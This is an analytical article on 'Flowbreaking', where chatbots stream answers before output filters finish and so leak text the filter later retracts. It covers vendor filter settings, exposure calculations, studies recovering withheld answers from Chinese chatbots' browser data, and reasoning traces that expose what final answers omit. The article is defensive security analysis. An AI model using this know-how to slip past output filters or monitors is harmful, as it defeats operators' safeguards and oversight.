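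The best match is MITRE's *CWE-1280*, for products that check permission after giving access. In MITRE's example, one line of a chip's code changes a protected value and the next works out whether the user was allowed to change it. Swapping the two lines solves the problem. The entry is worded for hardware, but people also apply it to software. GCVE's *Access Control Check Implemented After Asset is Accessed*, a page in a public vulnerability database, lists a September 2026 flaw in GitLab, a software development platform, under the same number.

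On the chip, swapping the lines has almost no downside, and the permission check has a definite answer. In a chatbot, however, checking first makes the user wait, and the filter has to judge the meaning of text that may be unfinished. Evron thinks the most likely reason for the design is that developers gave up some protection for speed. Streaming unchecked text is usually a choice by the operator, which is harder to correct than a programmer's mistake in the order of two lines because somebody in the company wanted it.

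A broader entry, MITRE's *CWE-696*, covers any set of steps performed in the wrong order. In one example, a program reads a whole file into memory, then checks whether the user owns it, and prints it only if they do. MITRE says the early read is unnecessary and may use a lot of resources, but the user never sees a forbidden file. Similarly, when a hold-back buffer is used, a rejected answer wastes computing time but exposes nothing. This is a good reason to distinguish between a model that writes forbidden text and a system that leaks it.

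### Control on the user's machine

Retraction is also unreliable because it depends on the user's browser. MITRE's *CWE-602* describes servers that rely on software on the user's device for protection, which fails because the user can change that software. The entry applies only loosely to streaming leaks, since it concerns attacks on the server and these leaks don't harm the server. MITRE's remedy is to repeat every such check on the server. For a chatbot, that means checking on the server whether the user may have the text before releasing it.

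MITRE still sees some value in checks on the user's device, because they give honest users helpful feedback. Retraction can similarly spare someone the rest of a disturbing answer they didn't want, but it doesn't protect against someone who was trying to get the text.

This view rests on complete mediation, one of eight design principles that Saltzer and Schroeder set out in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* in 1975. As Bartoli quotes it in *Saltzer and Schroeder Principles*, a system must check "every access to every object". If each chunk that leaves the server counts as an access, asynchronous checking breaks this rule whenever it sends a chunk before the check finishes. The principle concerns whether a person has authority to see something, so it applies directly to confidential data but only by analogy to dangerous knowledge, which the operator wants to keep from nearly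 everyone.

MITRE's *CWE-638* applies the principle by recommending that developers identify every path by which a program can reach sensitive material and route them all through a single interface that does the checking. In a chatbot, all text would have to pass through one point on the server before leaving, including error messages and answers that end early. Otherwise, an application can filter one exit well and still leak through another.

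Saltzer and Schroeder also treated control of information after its release as a separate matter. Carlstrom, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems Saltzer 1975*, summarises their levels of protection. The last is "putting strings on information", which means keeping control of it once someone else has it. Retracting a streamed answer is an attempt to keep such control, but the user can defeat it.

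Willison is right that the flaw isn't new. On balance, this supports the view that the weakness lies in the application, because security engineers knew about the mistake and had a remedy for it before chatbots existed. The name "Flowbreaking" is still a useful reminder to test the whole system. But it covers slow filters, software bugs and missing checks, and a team repairing one of these needs to know which it is.

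### What depends on the label

Evron asked vulnerability researchers, AI testers and system architects whether to call his finding a vulnerability, a weakness, an exploit or an attack. They disagreed, and he went with the majority. The label matters because companies send different kinds of reports to different people.

If a company classes a leak as a model failure, the report goes to the team that trains the model, which may be at another firm. That team can teach the model to refuse the question, but the next forbidden answer on another subject will leak in the same way. The company's own engineers can prevent such leaks on every subject by changing when the application releases text, and they will get the report if the leak is classed as an application failure. Reports can easily go to the wrong team. SiliconANGLE's headline put the vulnerabilities "in AI large language models", although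 the article quotes Evron saying that there is more to these systems than the model.

The standard categories give limited help. MITRE's *CWE-1426* describes products that don't sufficiently check AI output against their security, content or privacy policy. This seems to fit a streaming leak, but MITRE discourages analysts from using the entry for real vulnerabilities and asks them to look for a well-known root cause first. It also notes that AI security research has focused more on attacks than on the weaknesses that make them possible. Flowbreaking is an example, because it groups several weaknesses under the name of an attack. The security organisation OWASP has a category called *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling*, but it mainly covers output that an application passes to other software, rather than output that a person reads on a screen, such as a leaked password.

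Companies can still handle a flaw in AI output like any other product flaw. GCVE's *Improper Validation of Generative AI Output* lists a November 2025 vulnerability in GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Code, two programming tools, under the category that MITRE discourages using. The vulnerability has a public identifier and a description, so users can find out whether it affects them.

The label can also determine whether anyone gets paid for finding the flaw. Many companies run bug bounties, which reward outsiders for reporting security problems. If a bounty covers software flaws but excludes unwanted answers from the model, the company could accept or reject the same streaming leak depending on how the report describes it. A report that the chatbot said something forbidden sounds like a model problem, while a report that the server sent text its own filter later rejected identifies an application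 fault that an engineer can confirm from the server's records.

Red teams, which attack systems to test them, will not find a streaming leak if they test the model without its safeguards, because the leak depends on a filter acting too late. They will also miss it if they give the filter finished answers, because each answer is complete before the check begins. The model and the filter can therefore both do well in separate tests while the chatbot built from them leaks. Evron wants audits to cover the surrounding system as well, and says some teams already do this.

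Narayanan and Kapoor argue that developers willingly test their models for problems they can train away, but have less reason to look for misuse they cannot prevent. They recommend that outsiders test for such misuse. A streaming leak is easier to fix, but the fix makes the product feel slower, so an operator has some reason not to look hard for one.

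## How release settings decide what the user receives

Sending text before checking it gets answers to users faster but can let forbidden text out. The size of both effects depends on a few settings that a developer can change in a line or two of configuration. People who place the weakness in the application argue that these settings matter more than the filter's accuracy, which is true for some kinds of forbidden text but not all.

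### Four ways to check and send

An application can combine checking and sending in four ways:

1. **Check the whole answer first.** The server keeps the answer in memory until the model has finished and the filter has passed all of it.
2. **Hold back and check chunk by chunk.** A hold-back buffer collects a set amount of text, the filter checks it, and the server releases it while the model writes the next chunk.
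3. **Send and check at once.** This is asynchronous checking, and the filter stops the answer if it finds something.
4. **Send, then retract.** The application removes the answer from the screen if the filter later rejects it.

Users can't easily tell a hold-back buffer from asynchronous checking, because the answer appears gradually with both.

### What the vendors' settings do

AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes two modes for filtering streamed answers in Bedrock, Amazon's cloud service for language models. In the default synchronous mode, the server holds one or more chunks of the answer until the filter has scanned them. In asynchronous mode, the server sends each chunk as soon as it is available, and when the filter finds a violation, it blocks only later chunks. AWS says synchronous mode has "better accuracy" because it scans chunks before sending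 them, though both modes can use the same filter and rules.

Asynchronous mode also rules out masking, in which the filter replaces a sensitive detail, such as a card number, and lets the rest of the answer through. This is probably because the server would have to alter text it had already sent. A company that relies on masking to protect customer data loses that protection when it switches to the faster mode.

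Microsoft offers a similar choice for the OpenAI models it hosts on its Azure cloud service. By default, according to Microsoft's *Content filtering*, Azure buffers the answer, checks the buffered text, and either releases it or returns an error. With the optional Asynchronous Filter, Azure sends every token immediately. If the filter then finds a violation, Microsoft guarantees a signal within about 1,000 characters (roughly 170 English words) of the violation, and the stream stops.

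In one of Microsoft's sample records, a user asks for the lyrics of "Hey Jude" and Azure starts to stream them. The filter for copyrighted text then flags a stretch of 991 characters, enough for several verses. Microsoft's *Content streaming*, a newer version of the same guidance, explains that these flags apply only to text that Azure has already sent. Microsoft also warns that its commitment to protect customers against copyright claims might not cover material that the filter flags late.

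In another sample, which contains a harmless answer about colour, the filter's last report arrives after the message signalling that the model has finished. An application that stopped reading the stream at that message would miss any later rejection.

OpenAI's filtering software, Guardrails, can check the whole answer before releasing it or check it asynchronously while it streams to the user. In both modes, it checks the user's question first. A developer who wants a hold-back buffer has to build one.

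NeMo Guardrails, NVIDIA's filtering software, can send text to the user before or after the filter checks it. NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration* gives a default chunk of 200 tokens, and the filter also rereads the last 50 tokens of the previous chunk for context. A setting named `stream_first` is on by default, so the user receives each chunk before the filter checks it. When the developer turns this setting off, the user receives a chunk only if it passes the check.

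NVIDIA describes early sending in two ways that imply different amounts of exposure. In the configuration guide, the software sends a full chunk, checks it, and moves on to the next only if the first passes. That would limit exposure to one chunk, or about 150 words. In NVIDIA's blog post on the same software, tokens go straight to the user while a copy builds up for the filter, so more text could reach the user during the check. NVIDIA also claims in the post that checking chunk by chunk keeps unsafe content out of partial answers. This can be true only with early sending turned off, but the post's sample configuration has it turned on.

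Anthropic's guide to streaming refusals does not specify whether its filter holds text back before stopping an answer. Either way, a developer who builds on Claude can keep refused text from the user by holding the answer on their own server until the final message arrives, then discarding it if that message signals a refusal. Anthropic recommends retrying a refused request on another Claude model. If the application has already shown the partial text, the user could see the start of a blocked answer followed by a complete one from the second model.

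Turning on streaming therefore has different effects in different products:

| Product | Default behaviour with streaming on | Other option |
|---|---|---|
| AWS Bedrock | Holds chunks until the filter passes them | Asynchronous checking |
| Microsoft Azure | Holds chunks until the filter passes them | Asynchronous checking |
| OpenAI Guardrails | Asynchronous checking | Turn streaming off and check the whole answer |
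| NVIDIA NeMo Guardrails | Sends each chunk before checking it | Hold each chunk until it passes |

A company that moves its filtering from Azure to NVIDIA's software and keeps streaming on will start releasing text before checking it, unless someone also changes `stream_first`. An assessor who asks only whether the chatbot streams its answers won't notice that text now goes out before it is checked.

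The output filter may not be running. Kong's *AI AWS Guardrails Policy* describes a plug-in for Kong's gateway, software that sits between a company's application and its model provider. The plug-in sends text to Amazon's filter, and the developer can choose how many tokens of an answer to collect before each check. By default, the plug-in checks only the user's question, so the token setting has no effect until the developer also turns on checks of the answer.

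### Exposure and delay: an illustration

A short calculation shows what these choices cost. Its figures are invented for illustration and don't describe any vendor's service.

Suppose the filter runs every *w* characters, the server sends *r* characters a second, and the filter takes *L* seconds to reach a verdict. A forbidden passage, or violation, is complete at character *p*. With asynchronous checking, the filter first sees the complete violation at the next multiple of *w*, which is *w* × ⌈*p*/*w*⌉. (The brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.) More text leaves while the filter works, so:

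text sent after the violation = (*w* × ⌈*p*/*w*⌉ − *p*) + *rL*

If an answer streams at 300 characters a second, a filter might check it every 1,000 characters and take 0.4 seconds each time. If a violation is complete at character 1,240, the next check starts at character 2,000, after another 760 characters have gone out. A further 120 go out during the check, so the user receives 880 characters after the violation is complete.

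A filter twice as fast would reduce the leak only to 820 characters. Checking every 200 characters would reduce it to 280, because most of the text escapes before the next check begins. The size of the leak also depends on where the violation ends. The user receives only 120 more characters if it ends exactly where a check begins, but about 1,120 if it ends just after.

The formula assumes that the filter detects the violation at the first opportunity and that checks don't queue behind one another. It also doesn't count the violation itself, which the user has already received. If the violation is a password, the 880 characters after it hardly matter, and no choice of *w* or *L* would have kept the password on the server.

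With a hold-back buffer, the cost is waiting time. The user sees nothing until the first chunk is full and the filter has passed it:

delay before the first text = *w*/*r* + *L*

This delay is about 3.7 seconds for chunks of 1,000 characters and about 1.1 seconds for chunks of 200. The table compares the designs for a 3,000-character answer that takes ten seconds to write, not counting the model's delay before it starts. The last column assumes the answer contains a violation that is complete at character 1,240.

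| Design | First text appears | Harmless answer is complete | Characters sent after the violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check the whole answer first | 10.4 s | 10.4 s | 0 |
| Hold back, 1,000 characters at a time | 3.7 s | 10.4 s | 0 |
| Hold back, 200 characters at a time | 1.1 s | 10.4 s | 0 |
| Send and check every 1,000 characters | At once | 10.0 s | 880 |
| Send and check every 200 characters | At once | 10.0 s | 280 |
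| Send, check the finished answer, then retract | At once | 10.0 s | 1,760 |

The hold-back buffer finishes only 0.4 seconds later than the designs that send text unchecked, because the filter checks one chunk while the model writes the next and only the last check adds to the total. With small chunks, the user of a safe design waits about a second for the first words and then reads at almost the usual pace. Such a short delay weakens the argument that users won't tolerate waiting for text to be checked.

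Retraction looks worst in this table because the filter runs only once, at the end. An application can also retract text after asynchronous checking has stopped an answer. It then sends as much text as it would without retraction, and only the time on screen changes.

Developers can't keep shrinking the chunks, though. At 300 characters a second, a filter that takes 0.4 seconds per check and handles one chunk at a time falls behind if chunks are shorter than 120 characters. With 50-character chunks, the 3,000-character answer would need 60 checks and take 24 seconds. AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* lists a default interval of 50 characters for Bedrock's agents, so to keep up, a filter there would have to be faster than this one or run several checks at once.

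More checks also cost more. AWS's *Best practices for applying Amazon Bedrock Guardrails to code generation workflows* warns that a badly configured filter can cause higher costs, delays and throttling for programming assistants, which stream long answers to many users at once. Throttling means the service rejects requests that arrive too fast.

Running different filters side by side can shorten the wait. AWS's *Use the ApplyGuardrail API with long-context inputs and streaming outputs* (2024) suggests this for an application that buffers streamed text itself and checks it before display, though AWS did not build it into the example. Three filters that take 0.4 seconds each would delay a chunk by 1.2 seconds if they ran in turn, but by only 0.4 seconds if they ran together.

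### Order against accuracy

Suppose an operator can choose between two systems. The first system's filter recognises every violation but checks the text while the user is already receiving it. The second system's filter misses one violation in five but checks each chunk before releasing it.

If 100 answers each contain a password, a system that sends text before checking it leaks all 100, however good its filter. A system that checks the text first, with a filter that catches 80% of the passwords, leaks 20. For short secrets, the order of checking and sending matters more than the filter's accuracy, so the people who blame the application are right.

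The result is different if the 100 answers each contain 5,000 characters of dangerous instructions. If a filter can recognise the subject after 500 characters, the first system, which checks every 1,000 characters, sends at most about 1,120 more, so no user gets more than a third of the instructions. The second system gives 20 users the complete text. If the early steps are harmless without the later ones, the first system's accurate filter prevents more harm even though it acts late. This advantage disappears if the dangerous detail comes near the start.

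Operators can use an accurate filter and still check text before release by holding it in a buffer. The drawback of a slower filter also depends on whether checking comes before or after release. Suppose a better filter takes two seconds instead of 0.4. With asynchronous checking, exposure in the illustration rises from 880 characters to 1,360. With a hold-back buffer of the same size, the first text appears after 5.3 seconds instead of 3.7, but exposure does not increase. Checking first therefore makes it safer to use a slow, accurate filter.

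All of this assumes that a filter can recognise a violation in an unfinished answer, which is harder than recognising one in a finished answer.

### Why developers turn the buffer off

A hold-back buffer releases text in bursts, and developers can mistake this for a fault. AI SDK's *Azure OpenAI Slow to Stream*, a help page for a popular set of programming tools, reports that some users whose Azure chatbots streamed "slow and in big chunks" solved the problem by switching the content filter from "Default" to "Asynchronous Filter". This makes the text stream more smoothly, but it also releases the text before the filter has checked it. A developer trying to fix the display could change this setting without knowing that it affects safety.

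The page also describes a function named `smoothStream`. A function like this evens out the display of text that the filter has already passed, without affecting what the server releases, so it is worth trying before changing the filter.

Microsoft was once stricter about who could turn on the Asynchronous Filter. *Announcing new AI Safety & Responsible AI features in Azure OpenAI Service* (Zarfati, 2023) described it as exclusive to "approved, trusted customers", who had to apply and whose purpose had to fall within a set list, such as summarising, search or chat. Microsoft has since opened the feature to all customers, and anyone with permission to edit the filter settings can turn it on. Microsoft's warning about the risk has hardly changed, so the decision is no safer now that customers make it.

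Microsoft recommends the default mode for public chatbots in regulated industries and the Asynchronous Filter for internal programming tools and creative writing assistants. This advice is sensible when the concern is dangerous general knowledge, but an internal tool may have more access to confidential data than a public chatbot does. For example, a programming assistant that can read a company's code may also be able to read passwords that programmers have carelessly left in it.

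Microsoft says that customers who choose the Asynchronous Filter should also have their applications remove violating text from the screen.

### Violations split across chunks

Checking text before release can still fail if the filter checks each chunk separately. A password may begin at the end of one chunk and finish at the start of the next, and the two halves might not look like a password on their own. The filter then passes both halves, and the user's browser joins them.

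Splitting an answer into smaller chunks creates more boundaries between them. NVIDIA notes that chunks of 128 tokens reduce delay, but the filter may miss violations that run across chunks, while chunks of 200 to 256 tokens give it better context. NVIDIA's software also makes the checks overlap. By default, the first check covers tokens 1 to 200 and the second covers tokens 151 to 400. After the second check, the user receives only tokens 201 to 400.

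The overlap helps the filter detect a violation split across two checks, but the user still receives the first part because the server has already released tokens 151 to 200 by the time the second check runs. The overlap can also be too short. If a forbidden passage runs from token 100 to token 260, neither check covers all of it.

This gives small chunks a disadvantage that the delay figures don't show. Suppose a forbidden passage runs from character 901 to character 1,240, and the filter can recognise it only when it is complete. With a hold-back buffer of 1,000 characters, the server releases the first chunk, which contains the first 100 characters of the passage. With a buffer of 200, the server releases everything up to character 1,200 before the filter receives the end of the passage, so 300 of its 340 characters escape. Smaller chunks can therefore increase exposure when the server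 holds text back, although they reduce it when text goes out unchecked.

Keeping the end of each chunk on the server is a better remedy for short secrets. Netresearch's *ADR-088* (2026), a design record for AI software that works with the website system TYPO3, describes an access key that arrives in two parts. An earlier version of the software checked for secrets only after the stream had ended, so it could record a leaked key but not stop it from reaching the user. The new version always holds back the last 128 bytes, or about 128 English characters, until enough text has followed to show whether a key is starting there. The user receives the final characters when the stream ends, with a barely noticeable delay.

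Holding back some of the text works for keys and similar strings because they have a recognisable form and are short enough for the held text to cover any part still in doubt. It doesn't work for a rule that forbids a whole answer because of its subject. Netresearch concedes that its software can't enforce such a rule on a stream, because part of the answer may be sent before the verdict, and says that a hard block requires turning streaming off.

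### When the buffer is full or the filter fails

A hold-back buffer uses server memory, so developers usually limit its size. What happens at the limit matters as much as the limit itself.

The first version of Netresearch's live filter had a 50 KB buffer, enough for about 50,000 English characters. If an answer was longer, the software released the rest unchecked, so a secret in that part would leak. Few chat answers are that long, but a model writing a large program could reach the limit. The company removed this behaviour a day after the original decision. The filter now processes long answers in sections, so it can free memory without skipping any text. If an unbroken match is longer than 1 MB, the filter discards the excess.

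The separate check at the end of the stream, which records violations the live filter can't block, still has a 50 KB limit. The operator may have no record of a violation that comes past that limit.

Drupal, another website system, handles a full buffer differently. Its *Sensitive Content Stream Filter* hides any text, such as internal notes, that the model has placed between two markers. Text before the opening marker goes straight to the user. From that marker on, the filter holds everything until the closing marker arrives, then sends a replacement message instead. If more than 8,192 bytes build up first, the software processes the buffer early, sends the replacement message and starts buffering again.

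The text already in the buffer stays hidden, but the documentation is unclear about the rest of the notes. If the filter still treats them as sensitive after the reset, the user sees the message more than once. If it waits for a new opening marker, the user receives the rest. Drupal advises developers to raise the limit for long sensitive sections and gives 32 KB as an example, but that only makes the problem rarer. Developers should test the filter with a marked section longer than the limit.

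The filter can also fail outright. According to Microsoft's 2024 description of Azure, if the filtering system was down or could not finish in time, the request still went through unfiltered, and the response included an error message indicating that the check had not run. Security engineers call this failing open. It keeps the chatbot available, but even a system set to check everything first will sometimes release unchecked text unless the application detects the error and withholds the answer. Assessors can test for this by disabling the filter on a copy of the system and seeing whether answers still arrive.

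## What live chatbots have been found to send

Vendors' guides describe how much text an application can send before its filter acts. To learn how much real chatbots send, researchers have to compare the data that reaches the user's browser with the text that stays on the screen. Knostic had recovered a few deleted answers this way, but did not report how often it tried. Ablove and colleagues systematically compared the received data with the displayed text for five Chinese services: Baidu-Chat, DeepSeek, Doubao, Kimi and Qwen.

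In an example from Ablove and colleagues' conference slides, a user asks about mass surveillance in China. The server first sends a list of web pages, including a Wikipedia article and a Human Rights Watch video. It then sends about 120 words, a few at a time, on monitoring systems, a police app in Xinjiang and the detention of Muslims. The text stops in the middle of a sentence about security cameras, and the final screen shows only a one-line content warning, so the chatbot appears to have withheld the answer.

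### How the researchers found the leaks

The researchers worked with three experts on Chinese information controls to compile 80 questions likely to trigger censorship, each in English, Simplified Chinese and Traditional Chinese. Between 9 and 16 March 2025, they asked each service all 240 versions five times, for 1,200 runs per service. A program typed each question into a new conversation, so that earlier questions could not affect the answer, and saved the final text on the screen. It also separately recorded what the server sent. Any text in this recording that was missing from the final screen had been sent but either never shown or later removed.

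The researchers worked out where each block had happened from the order of the messages. If the server sent neither search results nor any part of an answer, they counted it as an input block. DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen send an explicit error in this case, and Qwen's error includes the stage. Doubao and Baidu-Chat send no such error, so the researchers relied on indirect signs, mainly a missing answer together with a pop-up suggesting another subject.

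DeepSeek, Kimi and Baidu-Chat sometimes blocked a response at the search stage, sending their search results and then an error or a stock refusal instead of an answer. Baidu-Chat could also stop earlier, after announcing what it would search for but before sending any results.

In an output block, part of the answer has already reached the browser when the filter acts. DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen again send an error that marks the block. Baidu-Chat's server sends no such error and delivers the complete answer, but the web page displays only some of it. A slow browser could have the same effect. The researchers ruled that out because particular questions produced the same cut-off across repeated runs, although only 13 of Baidu-Chat's questions did so in all five.

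Baidu-Chat and Qwen sometimes displayed a warning about sensitive content but left the whole answer on the screen. An assessor who counts every warning as a block would overestimate how often these filters block an answer.

### How much of a blocked answer arrives

All five services sent part or all of the answer to the browser when their output filters acted.

| Service | Questions it blocked at least once, out of 240 | Where most blocks occurred | What the browser received in an output block | What stayed on the screen |
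|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu-Chat | 186 | Output (79%) | The complete answer | The opening, sometimes a word or two |
| Kimi | 117 | Output (53%) | A noticeably shortened answer | An error message |
| DeepSeek | 88 | Output (62%) | On average, close to a full-length answer | An error message |
| Qwen | 62 | Input (74%) | On average, close to a full-length answer | An error message |
| Doubao | 14 | Input (89%) | Most of the answer, then an apology | An apology that looks like an ordinary reply |

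A chatbot can send much more text than it displays. In one Baidu-Chat answer about the Cultural Revolution, the screen showed one 28-word sentence, but the browser had received about 250 words because the filter had no effect on what the server sent.

Ablove and colleagues compared the average length of blocked answers with that of successful ones. A blocked answer can be long because the filter was slow or because the forbidden part came near the end, so length alone doesn't show that a filter was slow.

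A later test of DeepSeek illustrates the second reason. In Reporters Without Borders' *Controlling information in the age of AI*, testers asked the chatbot to list China's Nobel laureates. It named several scientists, and then the entire list vanished as soon as "Liu" began to appear. Liu Xiaobo, a writer who died in detention in 2017, won the Peace Prize in 2010. The only forbidden text the testers had received was the start of his name.

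The exposure in such a case is tiny if the operator's rule forbids only certain names, however long the deleted text. But if the rule forbids the whole subject, as it may for a question about Tiananmen Square, everything the server sent counts as exposure. The average lengths for DeepSeek and Qwen are therefore an upper limit on exposure, though they do show that these filters rarely acted before the user could read a lot of text.

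### The same question, blocked once and answered the next time

Input blocking was very consistent. When DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi or Doubao blocked a question at the input, it did so in all five runs. Output blocking was not. Of 349 questions that an output filter blocked at least once, only 29 drew an output block every time. (The 349 counts a question separately for each service. The paper's breakdown by service adds up to 32 rather than 29, but the share is below a tenth either way.)

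The difference arises because an input filter checks the question, which has the same wording each time it is repeated, while an output filter checks the answer, which changes from run to run. The answer changes because the software that runs the model usually picks each token at random from the likely candidates. For example, one answer about Chinese politics may name the president, while another refers only to "the leadership".

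Suppose the chance that an answer contains something the filter recognises is *q*, and the runs are independent. Then:

chance of a block in all five runs = *q*⁵

If *q* is 0.5, a question has about a 3% chance of being blocked in all five runs. Even at 0.8, the chance is only 33%. Kimi's output filter blocked 82 questions a total of 203 times, which on average is about half the runs for each question. If all 82 had the same 50% chance of being blocked in each run, we would expect two or three to be blocked all five times. Eight were, so some questions draw forbidden text much more reliably than others.

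The questions that most reliably led to blocked answers fit this explanation. When asked for sources of tension between the United States and China, Baidu-Chat's model nearly always mentions territorial disputes in the South China Sea, and the filter blocked the answer in at least four of five runs in every language.

The researchers also found answers that changed in substance from run to run. They asked Qwen in Simplified Chinese why Qin Gang, China's former foreign minister, lost his post. Four answers cited the official account and reports of an extramarital affair. The fifth denied that he had been dismissed and called the change a normal rotation of officials. Some of the inconsistency may still come from the filters, which the researchers could not inspect. A filter that is a language model could judge the same text differently from one run to the next, and a filter under load could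 act later than usual.

The model's refusals also varied between runs. Questions it refused at least once were refused in three of the five runs on average, always in the same stock wording. On this evidence, a government can't rely on training or an output filter to suppress a subject every time. The input filter comes closest, but only for questions that look sensitive in themselves, and it blocks them even when the answer would have been harmless.

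Filtering also varied by language. Qwen blocked two of three questions about disputed sovereignty at the input when they were asked in English, but usually answered both in full when they were asked in Chinese. Testing a chatbot in one language therefore reveals little about how it behaves in another.

An assessor can learn very little about an output filter from a single run. If a question produces forbidden text one time in five, a tester who asks it once has an 80% chance of missing the problem, and one who asks it five times still has a 33% chance. The figure to report is the share of runs in which forbidden text left the server.

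### Search results

When a service blocked a question after searching the web, it had already sent the search results to the browser, so a user could have the links without any of the answer. Kimi returned an average of 27 links per question, Baidu-Chat about 24, DeepSeek 18, Doubao 6 and Qwen 5. The most common sources included seven websites that China's national firewall blocks, among them Wikipedia and the *New York Times*.

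Searching may also make a chatbot more likely to write a forbidden answer. DeepSeek completed a search in about 15% of the runs that passed its input filter. After a search, it gave an unblocked answer 22% of the time, compared with 88% when it skipped the search. Retrieved pages put names and events into the model's input, and the model repeats them. But DeepSeek determines when to search, and it may search mostly for the more sensitive questions, which would produce the same figures. Qwen, by contrast, answered more often after a search than without one.

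An office chatbot could leak confidential data in the same way. Many office chatbots list the documents they used for an answer. If the server sends that list first, a file name such as "Redundancies, Leeds office" reveals the planned redundancies even when the filter blocks the whole answer. Developers can prevent this by keeping the list on the server until the answer has passed the filter, and by having the filter check the list too.

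### Displayed reasoning

Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer. If the application shows this reasoning, it can expose forbidden material before the answer begins. AWS's *Thinking encryption*, a guide to Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, notes that the reasoning comes before the answer in the response. A filter that checks only the answer therefore starts checking after the reasoning has been sent.

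*Chain of Risk* (2026) uses the term "leak cases" for unsafe reasoning followed by a safer-looking answer, and notes that correcting only the answer leaves the reasoning exposed. In an example from *Beyond Safe Answers* (2026), the final answer discouraged a physical confrontation but the reasoning before it had explored an unsafe strategy, so someone grading only the answers would have passed the model.

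In February and March 2025, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara asked DeepSeek's R1 model, in Chinese, to comment on 646 topics on which Chinese authorities had suppressed articles (*Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, 2025). They used DeepSeek's interface for developers, which returned the model's reasoning along with its answer. Twelve topics produced an error or a blank reply. For another 72, about 11%, the reasoning contained some of the topic's keywords but the answer contained none. Neither pattern appeared for any of 20 comparison topics unrelated to China, such as the 2023 Maui wildfires.

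This finding is easy to overstate because the keywords came from the question, so a model that merely restated the question in its reasoning would count as having mentioned them. Qiu and colleagues also gave R1's reasoning to a second DeepSeek model and compared its answers with R1's. Words such as "transparency" and "fact" appeared in many of the second model's answers but were missing from R1's. That suggests R1 left out content its own reasoning would have supported, but two different models would choose different words anyway.

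The results also do not show whether a filter or R1's training removed the sensitive content. Either way, the application sent the user text containing what the answer left out. Running a filter at a different time would not have prevented that.

How well filters handle reasoning is also largely unexplored, according to *TRACE* (2026). Its tests scored how well filters could identify the words that justify a verdict, with 100% for a perfect match. The best filter scored about 15% on reasoning, and slightly less on questions and answers. It may still have reached the right verdicts. But a filter that can't locate the harmful words can't mask them and let the rest of the reasoning through, so the application has to withhold all of it or risk sending the harmful words.

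Leading American developers have moved towards withholding their models' raw reasoning. OpenAI showed users only a summary of o1's reasoning, according to *Steering the CensorShip* (2025). AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* records that Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, while Claude 4 models return a summary. Anthropic's *extended thinking* links this change to "preventing misuse". For Claude 5 and later models, Anthropic leaves the reasoning out by default, and developers have to request the summary.

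A summary of the model's reasoning, like a safe-completion answer, omits most of the detail of a dangerous procedure, but omitting detail doesn't make a password safe to reveal. Anthropic says its summaries preserve the key ideas and are more detailed in the first few lines. If the model reasons about a customer's account number, the number could well appear in the summary. A developer who turns summaries on should therefore run them through the same checks as the answer.

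Claude 3.7 Sonnet had another safeguard for its full reasoning. When a passage raised safety concerns, the server encrypted it before sending it to the developer's application. Unlike a retracted answer, the encrypted block was unreadable to anyone who saved it, but the application could return it so that the model could continue from it.

### What has changed since March 2025

Ablove and colleagues measured political censorship, not safety filtering, and the two may behave differently. Chinese operators face legal penalties for publishing the wrong answer, so they have a strong reason to block widely. A filter for dangerous biology covers fewer questions, but they are harder to judge. The 80 questions were also chosen because they were likely to be blocked, so the blocking rates do not describe ordinary use. The leak mechanism still applies to any service that sends text before checking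 it.

The measurements cover one week. Smaller tests from public networks in Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan showed the same kinds of blocking, so the results did not depend on one location. But the researchers report that all five services had changed since January 2025, and they warn in their slides that the leaks may not last. Baidu-Chat, for instance, has since started offering DeepSeek's models.

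There is little later evidence. Meyer reported DeepSeek's vanishing answers in January 2025, and the test by Reporters Without Borders found them again no earlier than July. One answer, which compared Xi Jinping with Donald Trump and Vladimir Putin, appeared and then disappeared. DeepSeek was therefore still retracting text at least half a year after Meyer's report. The testers watched only the screen, so they could not measure how much text the server had sent.

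*Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the newer Qwen3 Max returned errors on sensitive questions, and attributes them to a server filter that blocks the question before the model runs. This matches the input blocking of March 2025 but does not show whether Qwen's output filter still acts too late. No full repeat of the comparison seems to have appeared.

Google users have described a change in the other direction, from stopping an answer to erasing it. In *Did Google AI Studio silently change safety filtering today?*, a discussion on Google's developer forum, people who used the AI Studio website to write fiction complained that its filter had changed around 10 March 2026. They said the filter used to stop an answer partway and leave the earlier text on the screen, but now erased the whole answer. One user reported losing a complete answer about a child eating ice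 cream in a café with his mother.

These are complaints from annoyed customers, and nobody in the discussion measured anything. Someone other users took to be from Google replied "I have not seen this change" and asked for a screen recording. One user then posted text recovered from such a recording.

If the reports are accurate, the change made AI Studio less useful without making it safer, and it may have let users see more of the text that the filter is meant to block. In the café example, the user saw the whole answer before it vanished. Under the old behaviour, the answer would have stopped where the filter was triggered.

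### When a fragment does harm

Whether a cut-off answer is useful depends on the shortest fragment that can do damage, which varies widely between kinds of content. The people least worried about streaming leaks argue that such answers are rarely useful.

Take a secret number of ten random digits, such as an access code. Each digit that leaks divides the remaining possibilities by ten:

possibilities left after *k* digits = 10^(10 − *k*)

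An attacker who has the first five digits of a ten-digit code still faces 100,000 possibilities. If the system locks after ten wrong guesses, an attacker with seven digits has a 1% chance of getting in, one with eight has a 10% chance, and one with nine is certain to succeed. Half a code therefore helps an attacker very little, and almost all the danger comes from the last two or three digits.

In practice this gives little comfort, because all ten digits will often travel in a single chunk.

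Other confidential data can leak from an incomplete answer. A reader who sees "£4.2 m" knows nearly all that matters about a budget figure, even without the remaining digits. If the temporary worker asks whether the company is planning redundancies, an answer that stops after "Yes" still reveals that it is.

The first few steps of a long procedure are often harmless, but the decisive detail may come early, particularly because chatbots tend to open with a summary. A partial answer can also be more useful to a trained chemist, who may lack only one temperature or ingredient, than to a beginner, who needs every step and would probably fail even with all of them.

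Researchers have started to study harm sentence by sentence. *HarmThoughts* (2026) labels 56,931 sentences from 1,018 pieces of model reasoning, 233 of which count as only partially harmful. With labels like these, an assessor could count the harmful sentences sent before a filter stops the text, instead of counting characters. The labels still describe the text, not what a particular reader could do with it.

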